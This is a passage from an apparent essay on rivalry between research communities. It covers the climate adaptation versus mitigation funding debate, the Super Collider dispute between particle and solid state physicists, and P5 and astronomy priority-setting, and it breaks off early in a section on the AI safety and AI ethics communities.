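It is much harder to say whether money per adaptation researcher rose or fell. The National Academies' *Emerging Needs in Decision Support*, an account of an American workshop, reports that federal agencies generally did not track or budget climate research as a separate category. They left some of it out of their climate totals and sometimes counted projects with only a small climate component. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for 2025 or 2026 that separates adaptation research from mitigation research.

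The American cuts of 2025 affected both adaptation and mitigation research. That April, the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 contributors to the next National Climate Assessment, which covers both subjects. Two scientific societies responded by inviting researchers to publish their work in a joint collection. Like the open letter from National Academies members a month earlier, this response shows little about how adaptation and mitigation researchers would behave if they had to divide a budget.

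### Public money for poorer countries

Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026) summarises the latest Adaptation Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme. Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in international public finance, roughly a tenth of the 2035 need.

The 2024 total was only about $1 billion more than the 2023 total, a rise of 3 or 4 percent that inflation may have cancelled out. UNEP's previous report put the 2023 total at $26 billion, so UNEP must have revised it upwards. Comparing the two reports directly therefore gives growth of between $2 billion and $6 billion, much of which comes from the revision.

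Mitigation and adaptation compete for funding because many of the same governments and banks pay for both. But the competition is only partly zero-sum. If a donor cuts its aid budget, an adaptation project can lose its money without any mitigation project gaining it.

#### The Green Climate Fund's balance rule

The Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries under the UN climate convention, has a rule to divide its money equally between mitigation and adaptation. It describes itself as the only climate fund with an explicit commitment to spend half its money on adaptation. It also reserves at least half of its adaptation money for especially vulnerable countries, meaning the least developed countries, small island states and African states.

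The Fund's success depends partly on how it counts. Besides the nominal amount, it calculates a "grant equivalent", which includes only the part of a loan that is in effect a gift. Suppose it lends $100 million on easy terms and the repayments are worth $70 million today. The nominal amount is $100 million, but the grant equivalent is $30 million. The Green Climate Fund's *Portfolio dashboard* gave these totals for July 2026:

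| Way of counting | Adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | $10.3 billion (50%) | $10.1 billion (50%) |
| Grant equivalent | $8.0 billion (60%) | $5.3 billion (40%) |

By these figures, about 78 percent of the adaptation money was in effect a gift, compared with 52 percent of the mitigation money. The difference makes sense because a solar plant sells electricity and can repay a loan, while a flood warning system usually earns nothing.

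The Green Climate Fund reported that 62 percent of its adaptation money, in nominal terms, went to especially vulnerable countries. Only 30 percent of its money for private projects had gone to adaptation since 2015, so the Fund had to give adaptation about 62 percent of the money for public projects to reach half overall. Adaptation's share of the money for private projects has risen to 41 percent in the current funding period, which began in 2024.

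The rule seems to have divided the money as intended. It is harder to tell whether it has improved relations, because nobody appears to have compared disputes on the Fund's board with those at a similar fund without the rule. The rule also can't prevent cuts to the Fund's total funding. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that the Trump administration cancelled a $3 billion American pledge in early 2025. The Fund still approved a record $3.26 billion for projects that year, but GCF Watch's *Green Climate Fund Seeks to Update its Strategic Vision* (2026) describes its financial future as "less than rosy".

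Most adaptation money also flows outside the Fund. Half of the Fund's 2025 approvals would be about $1.6 billion, roughly a twentieth of international public adaptation finance in 2024.

#### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

Governments argue about the total amount of adaptation finance at the annual UN climate conferences. In 2021, they set a goal of doubling it to $40 billion a year by 2025. At the November 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, the least developed countries proposed tripling that goal to $120 billion a year by 2030.

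The main opponents of a new target were the European Union and a smaller group of countries that includes Switzerland. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) reports that the smaller group feared the target would reopen the overall finance deal that governments had made a year earlier. Their stated objection was to reopening that deal, and they did not ask to spend the money on mitigation instead.

The final text called for "efforts to triple" adaptation finance by 2035, five years later than the poorest countries wanted, but gave no baseline year. Tripling the lowest estimate for 2024 would yield about $85 billion a year, while tripling the $40 billion goal would yield $120 billion. The $35 billion difference is more than all international public adaptation finance in 2024. UNEP expects $85 billion to $120 billion to cover only 20 to 29 percent of needs after inflation.

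The conference also adopted 59 indicators of progress on adaptation, from a list of 100 that experts had cut down from about 10,000. Governments that all wanted more adaptation disagreed about when to adopt indicators. Latin American countries wanted to adopt them at once, while the African group wanted two more years to refine them, partly because its members needed more money to use them.

A year later, at the conference in Antalya, Turkey, governments kept the tripling of adaptation finance off the formal agenda, according to *SA's triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda* (Mutsila, 2026). The hosts proposed an overall agreement, the "Antalya pact", but the revised draft left out the $120 billion figure and any call to move away from fossil fuels, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*. Governments did not adopt the pact.

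Observers disagree about who was to blame for the pact's collapse. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected it. Eco-Business' *COP31 falls short, and not just on fossil fuels* puts the number at around 90 countries, including the least developed countries as a bloc. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out over fossil fuels. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and rely heavily on unnamed sources.

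The pact was weak on both mitigation and adaptation, whereas a simple contest between the two should have produced a text that was strong on one. The division seems to have been more about who should pay and who depends on fossil fuels, and many of the countries most exposed to warming wanted emission cuts as well as money.

The governments did agree on some smaller matters. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists further work on the adaptation indicators and a decision that the Adaptation Fund, which is separate and much smaller, will serve only the Paris Agreement. The fund's new board will have 17 members, most from developing countries.

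### Does talk of adaptation weaken support for emission cuts?

The original taboo on discussing adaptation was mainly about attention and political will, which no one tracks in accounts the way they track climate finance. Porritt still thinks that talk of adaptation could weaken the effort to cut emissions. He cites an October 2025 letter in which Baroness Brown, who chairs the adaptation committee of Britain's official climate advisers, told ministers to prepare for at least 2°C of warming by 2050. Such advice could make ministers either complacent or alarmed.

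Psychologists use the term "risk compensation" when people who feel protected take more risks, as a driver wearing a seat belt might drive faster. In "risk salience", hearing about protection instead reminds people of the danger and makes them more eager to prevent it.

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments on this question. In the first, participants read one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which described it as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions, or make farms less vulnerable to drought. Because the technology was the same in each version, any difference in support for mitigation should have come from the description.

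The adaptation version appeared to raise support for mitigation among political moderates, but the second experiment didn't reproduce this. Neither experiment showed that reading about adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, tested the effect of information about the costs of adaptation in an online experiment with 2,000 people. In The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*, they cited Miami, which was spending an estimated $400 million to $500 million on raising streets and other measures against rising seas. Such information may modestly raise support for mitigation, according to a summary in Climate Advocacy Lab's *Issue*.

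This is a weaker test of the taboo than it might seem, because news that adaptation is expensive makes climate change sound worse, whereas Gore and Roberts worried about the message that adapting would be easy and cheap. The irrigation article comes closer to that message, but it didn't tell readers that adaptation made emission cuts unnecessary. Someone still needs to test that claim, since it is the one opponents of mitigation were making.

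A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, an experiment has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/1,000), or 0.125 standard deviations. That is a small effect, so an experiment of this size would probably detect a large drop in support but could miss a very slight one.

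Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh, in *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation*, note that earlier studies found that adaptation increased support for mitigation by making the risk more salient. A meta-analysis of the experiments would give a better estimate of the average effect, but nobody appears to have done one.

People's politics may affect their views on adaptation and mitigation more than what they have just read. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two preregistered experiments with American adults. According to its full title, whether people prefer adaptation to mitigation depends on their party and on how the researchers describe adaptation. But a person can prefer adaptation and still support mitigation as much as before, so this preference doesn't show that support for adaptation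 displaces support for mitigation.

The experiments give little support to the fear that talk of adaptation would turn voters against emission cuts. They can't rule out that politicians would use adaptation as an excuse, because a minister might cut the clean energy budget even if voters' opinions stayed the same. Testing that would require records of what governments spent and promised on mitigation before and after they adopted adaptation plans, and the same records for similar governments that adopted no such plans. The comparison is needed because a government that cares about climate change is likely to do more of both adaptation and mitigation.

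### Separate volumes at the IPCC

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. It divides its authors into working groups that write separate volumes. Since the 2001 assessment, one group has covered the physical science of climate change, another its impacts and adaptation to them, and a third mitigation.

Adaptation and mitigation need not be assessed separately. In the IPCC's 1995 assessment, a single working group covered the technical side of both, while another covered the economics.

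The adaptation and mitigation groups write separate volumes, with different authors, meetings and deadlines. Someone who studies how farmers cope with drought writes for the impacts volume, and someone who models the cost of replacing coal plants writes for the mitigation volume. Neither has much reason to ask whether a plan to grow crops for fuel would leave the farmers short of water, so the question may get little attention in either volume.

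The IPCC's structure probably reinforced a separation that already existed. Research on adaptation often concerns one town or river valley, while research on mitigation often uses models of the whole world economy. Because IPCC authors can assess only the available literature, two literatures would tend to produce two reports however the IPCC was organized. Comparing how often the two literatures cited each other before and after 2001 would give a better idea of how much the structure mattered.

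A chapter in the 2007 impacts volume on the relationship between adaptation and mitigation distinguished adaptation that affects emissions, mitigation that affects people's ability to adapt, and decisions that have to weigh one against the other. Working on the assessment also seems to have changed some authors' minds. According to the National Academies account, trade-offs had become clear during the writing, and many authors wanted future reports to be organised in a way that linked the two subjects. But some authors objected to instructions from above about how to structure their chapters.

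The IPCC's working groups have produced some reports jointly. All three contributed to the 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C, which assessed how mitigation and adaptation help or hinder each other. But the main assessments still cover the two in separate volumes. The joint work gave researchers a place to compare the two approaches, but it probably did little to reduce hostility, since the separation had mostly led to neglect rather than hostility.

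### Real trade-offs

Once the taboo had weakened, many people called for policies that would serve both adaptation and mitigation. There are many such policies. Roberts's examples were buildings that use less energy and stay habitable in a power cut, and a grid with many small power sources, which can lower emissions and cope better with storms.

The American researcher Susanne Moser thought calls to pursue adaptation and mitigation together were well intended but ignored some conflicts. In a 2012 essay, she wrote that some places lack the conditions for pursuing both, and that the two can compete for resources such as money and staff. Pursuing both at once can also have harmful results, even when there is enough money for everything.

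Air conditioning protects people from heat but uses electricity, so it raises emissions wherever power stations burn coal or gas. Growing crops for biofuel can reduce oil use but takes land from food crops. Nuclear plants emit very little carbon, but many are on coasts, where rising seas threaten them.

Technology can resolve some of these conflicts, but at added cost. The Green Climate Fund has put $295 million into a $6 billion desalination project in Jordan, one of the driest countries in the world. Desalination usually takes a lot of energy, so the project includes about 281 megawatts of renewable power. Jordan should get more water without a large rise in emissions, but the power plants add to the cost of the water.

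Moser also pointed to differences in history, timing and scale. Mitigation entered international policy earlier, and many adaptation decisions are local. A national energy ministry and a town's flood officer may therefore have no occasion to plan together, even if they agree. She thought ignoring these problems would undermine the integrated policy people said they wanted.

In disputes between fields, a researcher who points out a trade-off can look like an enemy. Someone who says that a biofuel programme will raise food prices may be right about food prices without opposing mitigation. If people treat the claim as an attack on mitigation, they will discourage the research they need to design a better programme.

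### Researchers or political strategies?

The question about research funding has no firm answer because agencies didn't keep suitable records. Public adaptation finance barely grew from 2023 to 2024 and was far below what developing countries needed. None of these figures covers the early 1990s, when the taboo took hold.

The hostile acts toward adaptation came from a politician and from governments. Gore's 1992 remark challenged its standing as a policy, and the convention's rules kept money from purely local projects. In one 2008 post, Pielke wrote of the "abuse" that advocates of adaptation received "from some quarters". In another, *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008), he described himself and like-minded scholars as "nonskeptical heretics" who accepted the IPCC's science but rejected common assumptions about policy. He doesn't say in either post that mitigation researchers had blocked anyone's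 grant or paper.

In 2007 Prins and Rayner criticised the Kyoto Protocol, and the Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed with them. Inkstain's blog post *Adaptation and Mitigation* (2007) accused Quiggin of reducing a complicated argument to a simple choice between adaptation and mitigation, since Prins and Rayner had written that the two "must go hand in hand". Quiggin replied that the blogger, following Pielke, was the one doing this. The exchange was irritable, but neither side was trying to deny anyone money or a post.

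The timing also suggests that money wasn't the main cause of the distaste for adaptation. That distaste grew as governments negotiated their first climate treaties, when advocates of emission cuts feared losing the argument. It weakened in the 2000s as warming continued, developing countries demanded help and Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The largest disputes over adaptation finance came later, after most governments had accepted that adaptation was necessary and had to decide who would pay.

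The taboo on adaptation has largely ended, but Porritt's worry about dilution shows that the argument over strategy continues. Most of the documented hostility was between supporters of different political strategies, with some researchers on either side. The record is lopsided because Pielke and his allies wrote much of it. It would also omit any reviewer in the 1990s who quietly turned down an adaptation project because the subject seemed defeatist.

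## Physics: the Super Collider dispute and joint priority lists

American physicists testified before Congress against each other's biggest project, whereas climate researchers rarely tried to take each other's grants. The dispute was between particle physicists, who use accelerators to study the smallest constituents of matter, and solid state physicists, who study how huge numbers of atoms behave together in metals, crystals and magnets. Many solid state physicists now call their field condensed matter physics. From the 1960s to the 1990s the two groups argued over which physics is "fundamental", which in practice often meant important enough to fund.

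### Two meanings of "fundamental"

The historian of science Joseph Martin gives the fullest history of the argument in *Fundamental Disputations*. Particle physicists held that the fundamental laws are those that govern the smallest pieces of matter and energy, since everything else is made of those pieces. Solid state physicists thought that fundamental discoveries were possible at many scales, though they gave different reasons at different times.

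Francis Bitter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made an early version of this argument in 1939. He argued that a science becomes fundamental when it finds general principles that prove useful in other research. By that standard, even metallurgy could qualify. Bitter later planned the National Magnet Laboratory at MIT, which opened in 1960 with money from the Air Force.

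Solid state physicists also had to defend the boundary of their field. In 1944 the Harvard theorist John Van Vleck objected to a proposed division for metals research within the American Physical Society (APS), because he didn't want people whose main interest wasn't physics to be "coddled". Roman Smoluchowski, who had proposed the division, replied that it would protect physicists from "an invasion and partition by powerful neighbors", meaning chemists and metallurgists. The society created a broader Division of Solid State Physics in 1947. This boundary work came just before federal money for physics grew quickly, and wasn't a response to cuts. In Martin's account, the growth kept tension between the new subfields low for about fifteen years.

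### The squeeze of the late 1960s

Federal funding levelled off in the mid-1960s, after physicists had built laboratories and trained students on the assumption that it would keep growing. The Air Force began pressing the Magnet Laboratory for practical results. In 1965 the laboratory's staff published 19 papers in the two leading journals of basic physics and 8 in the *Journal of Applied Physics*. In 1968 they published 18 in the applied journal, as many as in the other two combined.

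Benjamin Lax, the laboratory's director, was angry that other physicists seemed to be better funded. In 1967 he told the head of the National Science Foundation (NSF) it was "preposterous" that the country's only national laboratory for high magnetic fields was short of money while millions went to "redundant facilities". Martin thinks Lax almost certainly meant the accelerator laboratory near Chicago that became Fermilab. Its director, Robert Wilson, told Congress in 1969 that the new accelerator had nothing directly to do with defending the country "except to make it worth defending". Solid state physicists struggled to make that argument because federal funders associated them with transistors and other technology.

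Some physicists tried to change the criteria for funding. As early as 1964, Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that money would soon be tight. He proposed that, other things being equal, the most deserving field is the one that "illuminates most brightly" its neighbours, and he rated particle physics poorly. Victor Weisskopf, a particle theorist, replied that the particles in the atomic nucleus are the basis of all matter and therefore of all science. The two were answering different questions, since Weinberg was asking what other scientists could use and Weisskopf was asking what the world is made of.

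### "More Is Different"

Philip Anderson, a solid state theorist at Bell Laboratories, gave a lecture in 1967 that he published in *Science* in 1972 as "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the laws of particle physics, but denied that a scientist who knows those laws can use them to work out how large systems behave. Scientists can find simple laws by taking things apart, but he called rebuilding the world from those laws "all but impossible". He argued that each new level of complexity requires new concepts, and that finding them is as fundamental as finding a new particle.

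Anderson's example was ammonia, a molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists picture it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top, a shape that should give the molecule a positive end and a negative end. But the nitrogen passes back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens billions of times a second, and in a state of fixed energy the molecule is an equal mixture of the upright and inverted pyramids, with no positive or negative end. Anderson challenged his readers to predict this flipping from quantum mechanics without starting from the chemists' pyramid.

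Anderson's claim is about what people can do in practice. Max Dresden, a physicist who had worked in several subfields, went further in 1974 and argued that descriptions at different scales are independent in principle. Anderson's weaker claim was easier to defend, and it was enough for his purpose because a funding agency has to pay for research that people can carry out.

Anderson later wrote that the article was "unquestionably the result of a buildup of resentment and discontent", and solid state physicists had reason to resent their share of both funding and recognition. In 1970 the federal government spent $211.7 million on particle physics and $56 million on basic solid state research. The APS divisions for the two fields had 551 and 1,193 members at around that time, so spending was roughly $384,000 per member in particle physics and $47,000 in solid state physics. Accelerators are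 expensive, so this gap does not measure a difference in personal income. Between 1957 and 1967 the National Academy of Sciences elected 27 nuclear and particle physicists but only 6 solid state physicists.

Anderson also had a motive unrelated to budgets. In 1960 he had heard the Cambridge physicist Brian Pippard predict that solid state physics would run out of deep problems within ten years, and "More Is Different" is partly an answer to him. The funding squeeze probably gave Anderson a reason to argue publicly for an idea he already had. Solid state physicists might have resented the squeeze less if it had affected every field equally, but they were watching a neighbouring field get new machines while their own laboratories stagnated.

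### The cases for and against the collider

In 1983 particle physicists called for a Superconducting Super Collider, which would send two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 52-mile tunnel and smash them together. President Reagan endorsed it in 1987, and the government later chose a site at Waxahachie, Texas. In *Good-bye to the SSC*, Kevles puts the price at roughly $6 billion at first, $8.2 billion after design changes and almost $11 billion by 1993.

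Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for a theory that unified two of the forces of nature, made the best-known case for the Super Collider. He argued that if you keep asking why things are as they are, the explanations lead down to the laws of elementary particles. In his view, meteorology has no principles independent of the properties of particles, even though particle physics will never help anyone forecast rain. He said physicists had followed the chain of explanations as far as they could and were now "stuck". Existing theory couldn't explain with certainty why particles have mass, and the collider was meant to find out, above all by producing the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in the 1960s. Weinberg admitted that not everyone cares about such questions, just as not everyone likes classical music.

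Anderson replied that Weinberg had described one frontier of physics and ignored another, the behavior of large, complex collections of matter. He argued that these follow new laws, which are independent of the laws of particles but don't contradict them. He also objected to how money was divided. By his estimate, particle physics received about ten times as much federal money per researcher as other fields, while physicists with small laboratories had to promise quick, specific results. He wanted Congress to pay for more small, exploratory projects, which he also expected to be more useful.

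Both men had a point, but neither argument shows how Congress should spend a billion dollars. Even if weather depends on the laws of particles, the next discovery about particles may not be worth more than the next one about weather. The laws of complex matter could also be independent of those laws without being equally important. Weinberg agreed with Anderson that the NSF underfunded condensed matter physics, according to a passage from his 1992 book quoted in a reader's comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Anderson 90th*.

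### How the arguments changed in Congress

Members of Congress wanted to know what the country would get for its money, and both sides adjusted their arguments accordingly. Roy Schwitters, the collider's director, stressed benefits for computing, magnets and medical imaging. The cosmologist George Smoot told senators about sharing a plane with cataract patients on their way to laser surgery, then called physics the foundation of all the sciences.

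Leon Lederman, a former director of Fermilab, told the Senate that technological benefits "would be a crazy reason to build" the Super Collider. But Kevles reports that he also told a House committee that work on accelerator magnets had "enabled" magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Martin therefore oversimplifies in suggesting that the split was between generations, with older particle physicists relying on curiosity alone.

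Claims about MRI probably angered condensed matter physicists more than any theory of knowledge did. A deputy secretary of energy had implied that the collider itself made MRI possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate, answered that MRI would be "alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed". Woit quotes Anderson recalling that he left a hearing behind Weinberg and saw a senator warmly thank Weinberg for MRI, which had helped a relative. Anderson and his close friends had done much of the basic research behind the magnets.

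Anderson's argument became blunter. In 1972 he had avoided any appeal to usefulness, but in 1989 he told Congress that "dollar for dollar" his field had produced far more practical benefits than particle physics. He had also moved from saying that higher-level laws can't in practice be derived from lower-level ones to saying that they are independent. John Tyndall had similarly called science practical before one audience and pure before another in Victorian Britain.

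The opponents were hostile in the sense that they tried to deny a neighbouring field a great deal of money, but most of them opposed only the Super Collider and wanted particle physics to continue. Robert Schrieffer, another Nobel laureate, called himself a "loyal opponent" and said it would be "totally unacceptable" not to pursue particle physics at all. Some scientists on both sides were more openly contemptuous. Murray Gell-Mann, a particle theorist, used to call solid-state physics "squalid state" physics, and the materials scientist Rustum Roy described particle physicists as "spoiled brats" and was delighted when they lost.

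The timing suggests that scarce funding only partly explains the dispute. Federal funding for physics was rising quickly in the mid-1980s, yet Anderson was already campaigning against the collider in 1987. In a reply that year, *The SSC Deserves Better Criticism*, Lederman complained that Anderson had been making similar arguments since the dispute over Fermilab in 1970. In 1990, Congress passed a budget law that capped the domestic spending it votes on each year, including research, and barred it from moving savings there from defence. Opposition to the collider then became much stronger, and an official of the physical society called the collider "perhaps the most divisive issue ever" for physicists. Mervis reported in *More for SSC* that the administration promised not to take the collider's money from other research and that many analysts didn't believe it.

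The dispute began before money was tight, and it worsened when a rule made one project's gain look like a loss for all the others.

### Did the physicists' opposition sink it?

The House voted to end the Super Collider in June 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate rescued it. The House voted against it again in June 1993 and for the last time on 19 October 1993, by 282 to 143. At least 70 members would have had to change sides in that final vote to save it.

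A week later, *Looking Back* (1993), published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) policy news service FYI, listed nine reasons for the cancellation. They included the rising price, the federal deficit, poor bookkeeping, the lack of foreign money and the small number of jobs outside Texas. Opposition from other physicists wasn't on the list. Few members of Congress had argued that the science was bad, and Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the fight against the collider in the House, called it good science that the country couldn't afford.

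Other accounts mostly agree that the main causes lay elsewhere:

- Kevles emphasises the end of the Cold War, because Congress had long supported particle physics partly as a kind of insurance for national security. He also shows that newly elected members weren't decisive, since the members who had served before voted against the collider by 200 to 111.
- Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, blames the size of the project, which he thinks was more than American particle physicists could manage. A smaller collider would have had a much better chance.
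- Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that of the seven foreign countries officials hoped would contribute, only India pledged anything, and that was $50 million.

Supporters of the collider liked to say that a vote against it was a vote against science. Martin shows that opponents in both parties answered with the solid state physicists' argument that science has many parts and Congress may choose among them. This argument made it easier to vote no, though probably few members needed the help. Weinberg later said that Anderson's testimony was so honest that it may have helped the collider, and that a statement against it by the APS president at the time did more damage.

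### Where the money went

APS's *October 1993* recalls that physicists in other subfields saw funding for the collider as a zero-sum game. If they were right, cancelling it should have left more money for them. The table compares the Department of Energy (DOE) budget for fiscal 1994, which began in October 1993, with the one House and Senate negotiators agreed on for fiscal 1995. The figures come from DOE's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* and two reports by FYI, *Department of Energy FY95 Budget Request* (1994) and *DOE Appropriations Bill* (1994).

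| Budget line, $ million | 1994 | 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | 640.0 | No new money | −640.0 |
| Particle physics (other than the collider) | 617.5 | 646.9 | +29.4 |
| Nuclear physics | 348.6 | 334.7 | −13.9 |
| Basic energy sciences | 790.4 | 747.3 | −43.1 |

The collider's $640 million for 1994 was originally for construction, but Congress redirected it to closing the project down. The next year the collider's budget line disappeared, and the other three lines together lost $27.6 million. Of those three, only particle physics gained, and its increase was less than 5 percent of what the collider had received. According to FYI's *DOE FY1995 Budget Bill Goes To House Floor* (1994), a House committee said the increase would partly restore purchasing power the field had lost.

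The administration's request for basic energy sciences, the budget line that pays for much solid state research, had fallen by $49 million, and so had the part for construction. The request for materials research was up by just under 1 percent, so the line's fall may not have been as bitter a result for Anderson's side as it looks. FYI's *NSF FY 1995 Budget Request* (1994) shows a request for $9.4 million more for materials research at the NSF, but Congress funds the NSF through a different bill, so nobody can trace that money to the collider.

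Federal funding for physics research fell from $2.9 billion in 1993 to $2.2 billion in 1999, adjusted for inflation, according to FYI's *Report Quantifies Precipitous Decline in Federal Physics Research Funding* (2001). The Departments of Energy and Defense made nearly all the cuts. Funding for basic research in physics fell by only 5.2 percent, so most of the loss was in applied work. It is unclear how much of the 1993 total was for the collider.

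The physicists who expected a share of the savings were therefore mistaken. The caps covered all kinds of domestic programmes, and Congress could spend the savings on housing or leave them unspent. The opponents may still have been right to oppose the collider, because they mainly feared what would happen if construction continued. A machine that needed $640 million or more a year under a fixed cap might well have cost them more than its cancellation did.

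### How the 2014 priority list worked

Particle physicists have since become known for settling their priorities before they approach Congress. Their joint priority list comes from the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5, which a federal advisory committee sets up every several years. Ritz, who chaired the 2014 panel, explained its method to astronomers in *Briefing to Astro2020 about the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5)* (2019).

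1. **An open study without a ranking.** For about a year, roughly a thousand physicists in dozens of working groups discussed what the field could try to discover over the next two decades. They produced a 358-page book and deliberately ranked nothing.
2. **Fixed budgets.** The Department of Energy and the NSF asked for a ten-year plan under three budget scenarios. The first was tight and the second slightly better. The third had no limit, but the panel still had to put the extra projects in order.
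3. **Members who spoke for the whole field.** The 25 members came from universities and laboratories, several of them abroad. The agencies charged them with representing the interests of the field, not their own subfield or institution.
4. **The same questions for everyone.** Each major project filled in a standard form on its costs and staff. The panel also held three large public meetings and six town halls, half of them online, and discussed its criteria in public two months before the report.
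5. **Private decisions by consensus.** The panel kept its discussions confidential, and agency managers stayed away from the later large meetings. About half a dozen outside experts reviewed a draft.
6. **Public support afterwards.** The advisory committee approved the report unanimously on 22 May 2014. Within weeks, 2,331 particle physicists had signed a letter asking the agencies to carry it out.

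The panel rejected a large role in a proposed collider in Japan, which it judged the country couldn't afford. It also rejected the design of a neutrino experiment the previous panel had backed, because it found that the design wouldn't meet the experiment's scientific goals, and told physicists to form a new international collaboration to build a better one. Ritz concluded that "tough choices are rewarded".

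Such a process might reduce hostility for several reasons. Physicists whose projects lose have had a hearing and can see that the money would not have covered everything. Under the contest model, private lobbying also brings less benefit once the agencies follow a common list. The losers have a further reason to support the result, because everyone gains if Congress trusts the field. The U.S. Particle Physics Community (2014), as the signers called themselves, told the agencies that the field had "reached consensus" and now looked to them for support.

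The signatures are weaker evidence than they look. The professional division that had organised the open study also organised the letter, and anyone who had lost a project had reason not to complain in front of the people who control the budget. Nobody appears to have counted attacks between groups of particle physicists before and after 2014. The letter does show that more than two thousand people were willing to sign their names in support of a plan that left out many of the field's projects.

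### The budget since 2014

Congress liked the report. FYI's *Upbeat Hearing on P5 Report* (2014) describes members of both parties praising particle physicists for having agreed. The field's budget at the Department of Energy then rose considerably:

| Budget year | Particle physics, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 795.7 |
| 2014 | 796.5 |
| 2015 | 744.0 requested, about 766 approved |
| 2025 | 1,224.6 |
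| 2026 | 1,235.2 |
| 2027 | 1,120.5 requested, about 1,260 in the House bill |

The recent figures are from the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and slides by DOE's Regina Rameika, *HEP to DPF* (2026). The 2026 total includes $27 million for an accelerator programme that was previously separate. Excluding that money, the budget grew by about 52 percent in twelve years while consumer prices rose by nearly 40 percent, so the real increase was about a tenth.

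It is hard to say how much of this is due to P5. The budget of the department's Office of Science, which funds particle physics and several other fields, grew by more than 60 percent, from about $5.1 billion in 2014 to $8.25 billion in 2026. Funding for particle physics grew more slowly than that. Congress also loosened its general spending limits several times in those years. The previous P5 report, in 2008, was soon followed by a 15.6 percent increase and then five years of nearly flat budgets.

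The best argument for P5's influence is that funding largely followed the panel's recommendations. The 2014 report called for more construction and ranked the neutrino project first among large projects of its time. In 2026 that project and a related accelerator upgrade at Fermilab received $374 million. An agreed plan probably made such expensive projects easier to approve, but a growing budget for the whole office would have helped them too.

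Those projects are now crowding out other work. According to Rameika, construction and operations left $398.8 million for research in 2026, 8 percent less than the year before. The department and the NSF have also ended CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the early universe that the 2023 P5 report had ranked first among major new projects. If physicists learn that a high ranking doesn't protect a project, they may go back to lobbying separately. The next few years should be a better test of P5 than the years of growth after 2014.

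### Astronomy's surveys and two giant telescopes

American astronomers have set joint priorities through surveys held about every ten years since the 1960s. The National Academies organise the surveys. Committees collect proposals from the whole field, rank new telescopes and space missions, and send the list to NASA, the NSF and the Department of Energy. Government agencies and Congress have usually taken the rankings seriously.

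The surveys have had much more trouble with two rival telescopes, the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope, which its backers planned to build on Mauna Kea in Hawaii. Both projects began in the early 2000s, each with its own universities, donors and foreign partners, and both groups wanted federal money. The 2010 survey advised the NSF to choose one as a partner soon, but the NSF had no money for either, and the two continued to compete.

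In 2018 the two telescope teams switched to a joint request, arguing that astronomers needed a giant telescope in each hemisphere. The survey published in 2021 ranked the combined programme first among ground-based projects. This ended the public competition for a while, but the two telescopes together needed far more money than the NSF normally spends on construction. In 2024 the NSF's governing board recommended a limit of $1.6 billion and asked for a plan to choose between them. The following year the NSF said it would move only the Giant Magellan Telescope to the final design stage.

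P5 worked within fixed budgets and rejected projects itself, while the astronomers' survey ranked two rival projects joint first, leaving the funder to choose between them later. But P5's job was also easier, because most American particle physics depends on one federal department, which can end a project by refusing to fund it. A telescope with private donors can survive a low ranking while its backers keep looking for partners.

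### Quarrels that P5 can't settle

P5 compares projects that draw mostly on one budget. It can choose between a neutrino beam and a search for dark matter, and in 2014 it recommended more money for studies of the early universe that particle physicists share with astronomers. Officials at the department, the White House and Congress, not P5, decide whether the next $100 million would do more good in a materials laboratory. The administration's request for 2027, for example, would cut particle physics by about 9 percent and biological and environmental research by more than half, and no panel of scientists compared the two.

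Agreement within a field may not reassure scientists in neighbouring fields either. The Super Collider grew out of a 1982 community study by particle physicists, according to an official chronology reprinted on the web page *super collider*. Particle physicists were largely united behind it when Anderson testified. He complained that their field already received too large a share of funding, and more support from particle physicists would not have answered that complaint.

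## AI safety and AI ethics

Physicists could argue about what else the money for the Super Collider might buy. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued more about public attention, which is harder to measure. In 2023, members of two communities, AI ethics and AI safety, argued publicly about which dangers deserved that attention, although both wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

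### What each community studies

AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI systems already cause and who should be held responsible for it. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether commercial face-analysis software was less accurate for some combinations of sex and skin colour than for others. Other researchers ask whether people can challenge an automated decision, or how companies treat the workers who label their data. Researchers in the field often trace the harm to company decisions and older inequalities, which better software alone won't remove.

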